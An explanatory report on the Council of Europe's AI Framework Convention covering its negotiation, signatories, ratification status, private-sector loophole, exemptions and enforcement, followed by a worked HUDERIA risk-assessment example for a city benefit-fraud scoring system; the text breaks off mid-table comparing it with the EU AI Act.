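# Working on the Council of Europe's AI Convention

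## What is the convention, who negotiated it and where does it stand?

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its full title is "Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". A state that joins it commits to keeping all activities in an AI system's life, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024. Twenty states and the European Union have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it, and it is not yet in force.

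### The Council of Europe is not the European Union

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, based in Strasbourg. Governments founded it in 1949, and it is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court that applies it. People often mistake it for the European Union (EU) because the two share a flag and the EU has bodies called the European Council and the Council of the European Union.

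All 27 EU member states also belong to the Council of Europe, whose other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. Of the two organisations, only the EU can pass laws that apply directly in all its member states. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties directly on the companies that sell or use AI systems, and regulators can fine those that break them. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, its Committee of Ministers (the decision-making body of member governments) adopts them, and each government then decides whether to join. The convention will therefore affect a company in Oslo or London only through whatever Norwegian or British law the government has passed, or kept, in order to comply.

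A government joins the convention in two steps. It first signs, declaring that it means to join. A signatory does not have to carry out the treaty's obligations, though under general treaty law it should not undermine the treaty's purpose. The second step is ratification, the formal consent to be bound. In most countries, this comes only after parliament has approved the treaty and changed any domestic law that conflicts with it. A state or body that has ratified is a Party, but its obligations take effect only when the treaty enters into force, which happens once enough signatories have ratified. The EU has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

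### From feasibility study to treaty

Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the convention to May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, meeting in Helsinki, asked whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September, the Committee set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out. CAHAI published its feasibility study in December 2020.

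One choice in that study shaped everything after it. An ordinary convention would have contained concrete obligations and given rights to individuals and companies. CAHAI also described a looser option, the framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. Framework conventions are the exception among Council of Europe treaties. CAHAI saw three advantages in one for AI:

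- Detailed legal obligations for AI systems might be premature.
- States would be more willing to become bound.
- Rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

The second of these is the easiest to check against events, and the record so far is mixed. Signatures have come steadily, but two years after the convention opened for signature, only one signatory had ratified it.

CAHAI ended its work in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework. The Committee of Ministers then handed the negotiation to a new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), and asked it for a binding instrument "of a transversal character", or one that cuts across sectors. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and vice-director of the Federal Office of Communications, chaired the talks. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists ten plenary sessions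 between April 2022 and March 2024.

The explanatory report, the official commentary on the treaty, lists eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations: Canada and the United States, five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), Australia, Israel, Japan and the Holy See (Council of Europe, 2024). The European Commission negotiated for the EU. Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, alongside international organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO. CAHAI had recommended a text that states outside Europe could accept, and five of the eleven (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) later signed.

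Outsiders could follow the talks mainly through four drafts. The CAI's first draft, the "Zero Draft", is dated 30 June 2022. A revised version followed in February 2023, a "Consolidated Working Draft" in July 2023 and another draft in December 2023. Stoyanova found the first two largely alike. The substantive changes came in July 2023, when the negotiators removed, among other things, the direct regulation of private companies.

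It is hard to establish who wanted those changes. The public records of the plenaries do not give states' positions, and the drafting group, which worked on the contested wording, met in confidence. In February 2023 Schneider complained to the committee about leaks, including references to what particular delegations had said. He argued that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted publicly. In April 2025, after the negotiation had ended, the CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory papers were not open to the public. This secrecy is not specific to AI. In 1965 the Committee of Ministers rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory work on its treaties and chose instead to issue an explanatory report with each one. These reports help readers interpret the treaties, but they are not authoritative and do not show who argued for what.

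Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the United States, supported by the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, had pushed to limit the treaty to public bodies, and that the EU opposed this. It also said the negotiations were secret because the participating countries wanted to keep such positions out of public view.

Civil society organisations protested against being excluded from the drafting group in an open letter, published by the advocacy group CAIDP (the Center for AI and Digital Policy), saying they had lost the chance to take an active part in drafting. Stoyanova cites press reports that the United States had obtained their exclusion. According to the official account, 68 observers joined the negotiations "together with States". This is compatible with the complaint, because observers could attend plenaries and comment on drafts while states settled the wording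 elsewhere. The number of observers is good evidence that the process was open to many organisations, but not of how much they influenced the text.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) agreed the convention's final draft in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius that September and had ten signatories on the first day.

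### Who looks after the convention now

The CAI's mandate ended at the close of 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) replaced it. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET's mandate runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027. CDNET acts as "custodian" of the convention, following and promoting signatures and ratifications until the treaty's own body, the Conference of the Parties, can take over. It also continues the CAI's work on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems. Its remit is broader than the CAI's and covers new digital technologies in general, but at the first plenary, in April 2026, members had not yet decided how far beyond AI to go.

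CDNET elected Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish professor of constitutional law, as its chair and Schneider as vice-chair. They had held the same posts in the CAI after the negotiation ended.

### What the text contains

The convention borrows its definition of an AI system from the OECD: a machine-based system that works out from its inputs what to produce, whether a prediction, a piece of content, a recommendation or a decision, and whose output can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The AI Act's definition is closely aligned with it. The obligations then run as follows:

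- **Articles 4 and 5** hold the general obligations, to protect human rights and to protect democratic processes and the rule of law.
- **Articles 6 to 13** set out principles for AI systems, among them human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination, data protection and reliability.
- **Articles 14 and 15** cover remedies and procedural safeguards for people whose rights an AI system affects.
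- **Article 16** requires a framework for managing risks and impacts. Each Party must also assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.
- **Articles 17 to 22** concern implementation, including the rights of children and of persons with disabilities, public consultation and digital literacy.
- **Articles 23 to 26** deal with follow-up and oversight: the Conference of the Parties, reporting by each Party, international cooperation and oversight bodies at home.

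According to the explanatory report, the convention is meant to apply states' existing human rights obligations to a new technology, not to create new rights. States may use new or existing laws to do this, and Article 3 gives them further latitude in how they deal with private companies.

### Who has signed

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories.

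| Type | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states | 15 | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Other states | 5 | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation | 1 | European Union |

The EU signed on behalf of all 27 of its member states, and none of them, including France and Germany, has signed separately. Support looks strong among the Council of Europe's other 19 members, of which all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. Few states outside Europe have signed. China and India have not, and neither so far have Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru, although all five helped to write the text. The latest signature is Albania's, on 15 June 2026.

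The EU needed the European Parliament's consent to ratify the convention. The Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) gives the vote on 11 March 2026 as 455 in favour and 101 against, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova. The Council of Europe now correctly calls the EU the convention's "first Party", but the EU has no obligations under the treaty until others join it.

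### Four more ratifications

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It takes effect three months after meeting that requirement, as Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reported when the convention opened for signature.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, although all its members are. The convention still needs four more ratifications, three from member states and one from any signatory. In practice the three will have to come from the 15 in the table, since the EU has acted for its own members and the other four Council of Europe member states have not signed. Only one ratification was on record in late October 2026, so even if four governments had ratified the next day, the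 convention could not have entered into force before late January 2027.

No government appears to be about to ratify the convention. At CDNET's first plenary, Moldova, Canada and Israel spoke of efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). If all three succeed, the convention will have four ratifications, but Moldova's will be the only one from a member state. Two more member states would still have to ratify, so the convention would enter into force on its sixth ratification. Ratifications by non-members such as Canada and Japan can't replace those of member states.

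Switzerland has the most detailed public plan. Its government, the Federal Council, decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify and signed six weeks later. Officials are drafting a bill with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The date has slipped. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* page gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for a bill for public consultation, but the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page, dated 28 October, puts the consultation in spring 2027. Parliament will get the bill only after the consultation, so Swiss ratification before 2028 looks unlikely.

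The British government has given no date for ratifying the convention. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026 when the United Kingdom would ratify, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) shows. He asked again on 23 June. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She added that it suits Britain's practice of leaving AI to the regulators of each sector, but did not say when or whether the United Kingdom would ratify. If the government is right that the treaty demands so little change, low priority seems a likelier cause of the delay than legal preparation.

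Norway and Ukraine have both signed the convention and declared how they will treat private companies under it. Norway made its declaration on the day the convention opened for signature, and Ukraine made its declaration in May 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification by either country.

### The United States

The United States helped to shape the text and signed it on the first day, under President Biden. In June 2026 the State Department official Jacob Helberg set out the current administration's opposition to global AI standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Helberg left room for working with other countries on specific harms, such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said that the administration had not decided how. President Trump has also ordered the United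 States to withdraw from several international bodies.

Helberg's remarks were about global standards in general and were not a decision on this treaty. The American signature still stands, and CDNET's page still lists the United States as an observer state. But an administration that rejects global AI standards is unlikely to seek ratification of a binding AI treaty, and ratification would usually require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The convention can enter into force without the United States if four other signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states.

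## Does the convention have teeth?

The convention binds states and reaches companies only through what those states do. No international body can fine a state for breaking it, and nobody can take a complaint under it to an international court. Critics call it weak because it leaves states too free in dealing with companies, exempts security work, words its duties vaguely and has no enforcer. The case for the convention is most convincing for people in Council of Europe member states, who can already take their governments to the human rights court in Strasbourg, and least convincing for people harmed by a private company in a state that relies on voluntary measures.

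### States choose how to deal with private companies

Article 3 divides the users of AI into two groups. The first is public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, and each Party must apply the whole convention to them. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines "public authority" broadly, from supranational bodies to municipalities, and treats a company working under a public contract as acting for the state.

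For all other private actors, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can either bring them under Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, remedies and risk-management duties, or take "other appropriate measures". The Party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time.

According to the explanatory report, this duty is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and voluntary measures can count towards it. A government might therefore try to meet the duty with a code of conduct that companies are free to ignore. No Party has yet had to defend such a code, so it is unclear whether one would be enough on its own.

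The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of the national parliaments, reviewed the draft in April 2024. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Þórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, called the arrangement "à la carte" in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the opinion it drafted, her committee called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole", because private companies build and run many of the AI systems that affect people's rights. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, saw "an important protection gap" for the same reason. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* quotes its European director, Karine Caunes, urging governments to adopt the Assembly's recommendations before they approved the treaty.

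The negotiators' main defence is that some states would not have accepted equal coverage of public and private bodies. The explanatory report also says the negotiators expect states that choose other measures to change their approach as their regulation of the private sector develops. Ævarsdóttir had wanted equal coverage but accepted that reopening the issue was unrealistic. She would have settled for an opt-out with strict conditions. Companies would then have been fully covered by default, and a government that wanted less would have had to exclude them openly. The final text has no default, so a government can choose the weaker option without appearing to opt out.

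### One hiring tool, three declarations

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU on private actors. Suppose the treaty is in force, all three are Parties, and a private company uses software to score job applicants.

- Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. It would need laws or other measures, new or existing, against unlawful discrimination by the software and for assessing its risks. If the software significantly affected applicants' rights, a rejected applicant should also be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority.
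- Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" but has not named any. It would have to do something about the risks, but an applicant could not tell from the declaration what that would be.
- The EU has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Once those rules take effect, the company and its supplier will have duties that regulators can enforce with fines.

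Norway's promise is clearer than Ukraine's, but the practical difference could be small. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because a state has wide discretion under either. Norway could rely on existing laws, and Ukraine could pass a strict new one.

If a contractor used the same software to choose recruits for a police force, the whole convention would apply in all three places, regardless of the declarations, because the contractor would be acting for a public authority. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

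An intelligence agency could probably use the software without applying the convention. The national security exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, not on who carries it out, so a private firm vetting the agency's analysts would benefit from it too. The agency would find it harder to argue that choosing its canteen staff protects national security.

### Security, defence and research

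A Party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The negotiators took the wording of that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit.

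Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on companies but not on national security. She pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights already lets states limit many rights for security reasons if the limits are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and proposed a similar approach for the AI convention. An association of non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe added that there is no good reason to exempt security work from a treaty that creates no new rights.

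Existing human rights law continues to apply, so someone under unlawful surveillance in a member state can still take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. But the state would not have to follow the convention's own rules on documenting systems, assessing risks and giving people the information they need to contest a decision. Those rules would be especially useful in security work, where people seldom know that a system has assessed them. The AI Act also does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

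The research exemption is narrower. It covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and it does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that tested its scoring software on invented applicants would be exempt, but not if it used the software to reject real applicants during a trial. The explanatory report says that once a system is available for use, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention as well, so developers cannot count on the exemption to excuse choices they made during research.

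### What the negotiators took out

The published drafts show that the treaty was once more demanding. The table draws on Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts with the final text.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Direct coverage, alongside public bodies | Measures of each state's choosing |
| Individual rights | Rights to see records, to have a human review a decision and to know when one is dealing with AI | No such named rights; states "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with AI |
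| Levels of risk | Separate levels, with full or partial bans on unacceptable systems | No levels; each state considers whether a ban or moratorium is needed |
| Use by public bodies | A legal basis and a prior check that the use is necessary and proportionate | A general duty to keep AI consistent with human rights obligations |
| Supervision | National authorities, with a procedure that could lead to a ban | "Oversight mechanisms" whose role each state decides |

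The drafters first removed the risk levels, in the revised draft of early 2023. That July, they removed most of the named rights and the direct coverage of companies. Human review remains only in the explanatory report, as an example of a safeguard for decisions that AI makes or substantially informs.

The Assembly's committee proposed eleven amendments in April 2024. They would have restored a reference to human review, protected whistleblowers and given national oversight bodies powers to investigate and to act on complaints. None appears in the treaty text. Negotiators did strengthen one part of the treaty late in the talks, by adding a duty to report in the compromise over companies.

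The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024), the EU's privacy watchdog, took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation. Days before the negotiators finished, it warned that the draft could prove "a missed opportunity". It objected to the text's "largely declarative nature" and predicted that countries would apply such general provisions differently. It also wanted "red lines", or bans on some uses of AI, and cited as a model the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, which has a protocol prohibiting human cloning.

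Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but she does not think abstract duties have to be weak. She mainly compares the convention with the AI Act, which reserves many of its duties for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a system used in a listed area, such as asylum or recruitment, can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Stoyanova finds these exceptions ambiguous. The convention's general duties apply to every AI system that could interfere with human rights, so a company or ministry cannot avoid them by arguing that its system is not high-risk.

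Her argument shows that the convention's coverage is broad, but not that states will do much with it. The convention has its own thresholds, since the duties to give people information and safeguards apply only where a system "significantly" affects human rights, and each state judges when that is so. The AI Act's exceptions are also narrower than they first appear, because a system that profiles people in one of the listed areas always counts as high-risk. That would cover most software that scores job applicants.

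Stoyanova also concedes that the treaty does little to spell out what human rights law requires of AI, although the feasibility study had named this as a gap to fill. The strength of the general duties will depend on whether national authorities and courts give them specific content. The EDPS expected them to do so inconsistently, while Stoyanova thinks the principles can guide them.

### Enforcement without an international court

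States that disagree about the convention must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty's body, the Conference of the Parties, can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one. It can also identify problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations are not binding, although the explanatory report says Parties should take them into account in good faith.

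The treaty does not fix how often the Conference must meet. The Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The explanatory report says the Conference can meet only if one of them asks, but the treaty's wording should prevail because the report is not authoritative. The Conference must also adopt its rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so it can't stay idle indefinitely.

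Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report must cover what it has done about private companies as well as public bodies. Ævarsdóttir saw this as compensation for the loophole, and expected reporting and peer pressure to bring improvements over time. That could work on governments that care about their reputation. A government that reports only a voluntary code faces criticism at most, and the treaty sets no penalty for a late or empty report.

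The stronger obligations are domestic. Under Article 26, each Party must have at least one body that oversees compliance. The body must work independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A state can give the job to an existing regulator, and the explanatory report allows oversight functions inside government departments. Stoyanova notes that the report calls for distance from government and parliament but does not mention distance from companies. The treaty also does not require the body to have the power to impose penalties.

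Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations that result from AI. A state must make sure that relevant information about systems with significant effects on human rights is documented and available to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision, and they must have an effective way to complain to the authorities. This could help someone who has lost a benefit and can't find out why. But the duty to provide a remedy applies only as far as a state's existing international obligations require one and its own legal system allows.

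The European Court of Human Rights may also give the treaty some force. It cannot hear a complaint that a state has broken the AI convention, but it often uses other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova suggests, for example, that the principle of human dignity could support a right, in some situations, not to be subject to a decision made by AI. The court might use the AI convention this way even in a case against a state that has not ratified it. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the court relied partly on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted.

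So far this is only a possibility. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the court had not yet ruled on harm caused by AI. The closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. The court also has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, so people in those countries would have to rely on their own courts and regulators.

### What does the treaty add to the AI Act?

Unlike the AI Act, the convention sets no penalties and prohibits no specific use of AI. Under the Act, a large company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%.

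The EU does not plan separate legislation to carry out the treaty. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposed decision on ratification, under which the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Ratification therefore changes very little for a company in Paris or Madrid.

The convention does make the EU answerable to other countries. The EU will have to report to the other Parties once the convention is in force, and it could not repeal the AI Act's protections without finding another way to meet its obligations. This constraint is modest because the convention's duties are so general that the EU could weaken many of the Act's rules and still comply, and because any Party can leave on three months' notice.

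The convention could do more in countries that have no equivalent of the AI Act. EEAS's *Text of first legally binding global instrument to address risks*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, called the draft "an effective legal framework at the global level", but the EU had helped to negotiate it and there was no evidence yet of any effect. The best evidence since then is the bill that Swiss officials are drafting to ratify the convention. The British government, by contrast, stresses that the convention creates no new human rights obligations, so it may change very little there.

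### Do soft treaties harden over time?

Defenders of the convention often argue that it is a beginning. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had wanted a stronger text, made this case after the negotiations in comments that Ævarsdóttir quotes. He said that the committees set up under the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions had helped turn those treaties into global benchmarks. The Conference of the Parties could do the same for AI.

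The data protection treaty, Convention 108, gives this argument some support. It opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985, so the AI convention's slow start is not unusual. Fifty-five states have since joined, nine of them from outside the Council of Europe. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the Strasbourg court referred to the treaty when it ruled that a file card the Swiss authorities kept on a businessman fell under his right to private life.

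The text also became tougher when governments agreed a revised version, Convention 108+, in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless someone considers their views. It also says supervisory authorities must be able to issue decisions on violations and may impose administrative penalties. It applies to national security, with some exceptions. Critics found much the same provisions missing from the AI convention.

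But Convention 108 was firmer from the start. Its 1981 text covered private companies and let people see and correct the data held about them. Even so, its revision came 37 years later, and by early 2025 too few states had ratified the revision for it to take effect.

Much of the pressure on companies to protect personal data came from EU law rather than from Convention 108 itself. The EU's 1995 data protection directive built on the convention's principles, and the General Data Protection Regulation later added large fines. With AI, the EU adopted its law before the treaty opened for signature, so the next round of tougher rules would have to come from the Conference of the Parties, the courts or governments outside the EU.

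Changing the treaty would be difficult. An amendment takes effect only when every Party has accepted it, and according to the explanatory report, major changes are expected to come through separate protocols, which governments would have to negotiate and ratify. Non-binding guidance is easier to produce. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reported that the organisation was preparing guidelines on chatbot memory, AI agents and leaks of training data, with adoption planned for November 2026. Such guidance can keep up with new products, but a company that ignores it does not break the law unless a national legislature, regulator or court has made the same rule binding.

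## How does a HUDERIA assessment work?

HUDERIA is a set of steps and questions for working out how an AI system could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and what to change before it does. It has no legal effect, so a ministry, city or company can use all of it, part of it or none. Users also choose how to turn the answers into a risk level, so two teams could reach different results for the same system.

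### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the convention requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. These measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is, apply throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights could be affected.

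The article requires a Party to consider a ban or moratorium only for uses of AI that the Party itself judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report advises governments to review any ban periodically, so that they can lift it if the risk falls.

A government can meet Article 16 by writing risk categories into law, having developers and users assess their own systems, or doing both. According to the explanatory report, the aim is a "uniform approach" to assessing risk, using a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria". HUDERIA offers a shared vocabulary and long lists of questions, but few such criteria.

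The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), published in April, lets Parties adapt HUDERIA or use something else, provided they meet their treaty obligations. The drafters added that its question lists are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice. A government therefore can't prove that it complies with Article 16 just by completing a HUDERIA assessment.

The method began at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, after the CAHAI's policy group asked it for a proposal. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method in more than 300 pages. On 28 November 2024, the CAI adopted a version of little more than 20 pages, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

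The detailed questions came later, in the resources for COBRA, the first of the four elements. The Committee of Ministers approved these resources on 25 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) page. They are lettered A, B, C, E and F. The CAI considered a Resource D but left it out, though it may still be added in the future. The April edition also lacks a section on roles and responsibilities and the resources for stakeholder engagement. CDNET was due to develop these in 2026.

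### COBRA: deciding how much assessment a system needs

In this invented example, a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 people and wants an AI system to score their claims for fraud. The city would send the 5% of claims with the highest scores to an investigator and stop payment on those claims until the investigator had finished.

COBRA, or context-based risk analysis, starts with **scoping**. The city puts together a team that includes a data scientist, a human rights lawyer and a benefits caseworker. They record what the system is for, what data it uses, how much humans intervene, whom it could affect and who is responsible for each part. They note that a private supplier trained the model on the city's past fraud investigations and checked it for accuracy but not for bias.

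The team then looks for **risk factors**, conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Resource A covers the setting in which the system will operate, Resource B its design and Resource C its deployment. One question in Resource A is whether the system could disproportionately affect people in vulnerable situations, and the example given there is a tool that social workers use to decide who gets benefits. The city's team records four factors:

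- Past investigators concentrated on two poor districts, so the model may have learned where they looked rather than where fraud occurred.
- A high score stops payment before anyone has examined the claim.
- Investigators have had no training in the system's limitations.
- The city could check claims against tax records instead, without using AI.

The third step is **mapping** the possible impacts. Resource E describes seventeen areas of concern, and Resource F matches them to sectors. For public benefits, it lists seven areas, including privacy, equality, property and the rights of children. The team must turn these into specific harms to particular groups and rate each harm on four variables. The team's first entry is that honest claimants lose their rent money.

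| Variable | Meaning | The city's first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | Serious: people could fall behind on rent |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | Up to 2,000 people a year, for about four weeks each |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation | Good: the city would repay the money |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Possible: the error rate in this city is unknown |

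Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. Severity and probability then inform the risk level, but the Council of Europe prescribes no formula, weights or thresholds for combining them. Users may devise a calculation, matrix or set of rules, or rely on qualitative judgement. The only guidance is that a method may consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many and, for democracy and the rule of law, widespread and lasting effects.

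The 2022 proposal did have a rule. Leslie and colleagues scored each harm for its gravity, the number of people affected and its likelihood, which ran from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). Their worked example adds up the scores:

- severity = gravity + people affected
- risk index number = severity + likelihood

In that example, a total of 5 is a low risk, 6 is moderate and 7 is high. Suppose the city's frozen payments score 3 for gravity and 1 for people affected. If the harm is "possible" (2), the total is 6 and the risk is moderate. If it is "likely" (3), the risk is high.

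This arithmetic is less precise than it looks, because the scores only rank harms and adding them assumes that one step up in gravity matters as much as one step up in likelihood. The sum also leaves out reversibility. But an outsider could see how a team had reached its result and challenge a particular score.

The idea of a common rule was still current in July 2024, when Pak, a legal adviser to the CAI, gave the presentation *Introducing the HUDERIA* (2024) and described a "risk calibration mechanism" that combined scale, scope and likelihood. The April 2026 edition leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team. A hospital and a bank can therefore use methods that suit them, but a city that is keen to launch its system can also choose a rule that produces a moderate score. The invented city chooses a strict rule, under which any serious harm that is at least possible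 counts as high risk, however few people it affects.

The last step of COBRA is **triage**. If a system is unlikely to have any significant impact, the assessment can end there. It can also end if the team decides not to build the system because it is incompatible with human rights. Otherwise the team goes on to the other elements, in as much depth as the risk justifies.

Triage also includes the "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. The team considers whether existing methods would work better, whether the data are good enough, whether the impacts would be fair across groups, whether the city has the staff to manage the risks, and how someone could misuse the system. The city's answers are mixed. It sends the system for full assessment, forbids its use on live claims in the meantime, and asks its finance department to estimate the cost of the tax-record check.

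### Consulting the people affected

Stakeholder engagement is optional, even for a risky system. It has five steps: working out who has a stake, reflecting on the team's blind spots, setting objectives, choosing a method and carrying it out. In the second step, called "positionality reflection", team members consider how their background and training limit what they notice; in the city, for example, nobody on the team has ever claimed housing benefit.

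The team therefore interviews caseworkers, a tenants' advice charity and claimants, including recent migrants and people with disabilities. It provides interpreters, and it meets people in person because some have no internet access. Above all, claimants say that four weeks without rent money can lead to an eviction notice. Several also say they could not understand the city's letters about earlier investigations. The team records both points and tells the participants what it will do about them.

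### Assessing the harm and changing the system

The risk and impact assessment goes back over the harms from COBRA in more detail. The team works out how each harm could happen, looks for any it has missed, and then rates the four variables again. To do this, the city runs the system on last year's claims without acting on the scores.

The system flags 2,000 claims. Investigators find no fraud in three-quarters of a random sample of them, which suggests that about 1,500 honest people would have lost their payments. The system flags 360 of the city's 3,000 recent migrants, or 12%, compared with 4.4% of other claimants. The Council of Europe calls the share of a group that a system harms the group's "level of exposure", and gives the example of people on low incomes and a model that allocates public benefits.

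The team raises its probability rating from possible to likely. It lowers its reversibility rating from good to poor, because repaying the money does not give an evicted tenant their home back. It also adds discrimination against migrants as a separate harm. None of this would have been clear from the supplier's accuracy figures.

The mitigation plan sets out what the city will do. HUDERIA ranks the options from best to worst: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position or compensate them. The city makes these changes before launch:

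- **Avoid:** a high score no longer stops payment. Only an investigator can do that, after examining the evidence and hearing from the claimant.
- **Reduce:** the supplier retrains the model with results from randomly selected claims, and the city tests it again for differences between groups. Investigators learn about its typical errors.
- **Restore:** if an investigator stops a payment wrongly, the city repays it within five days and contacts the landlord.
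- **Compensate:** the city covers late fees and other costs that repayment does not make good.

The plan names the official responsible for each measure. It also explains in plain language how a claimant can see the reasons for a decision and complain. The city must still meet its legal duties, and promising compensation does not make unlawful discrimination by the system lawful.

The team then returns to the zero questions. It finds that the tax-record check is cheap but misses people who hide cash income, so the city decides to use both the check and the AI system, starting the system in one district for six months. Another city could reasonably have dropped the system. HUDERIA gives the team a reason to consider dropping it, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the team must do so.

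**Iterative review** continues until the city retires the system. New data, a software update, a change in benefit rules or a serious incident could make the original assessment out of date. The text leaves the timing and triggers open, so the city chooses to review the system every six months, and immediately if the gap between groups widens or complaints rise sharply.

### How does it compare with the AI Act's assessment?

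Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. If the invented city is in the EU, its system is probably high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The city would then have to do this assessment even if it did not use HUDERIA.

| | HUDERIA | Article 27 assessment |
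|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any public or private body that chooses to | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most listed high-risk uses; also users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing |
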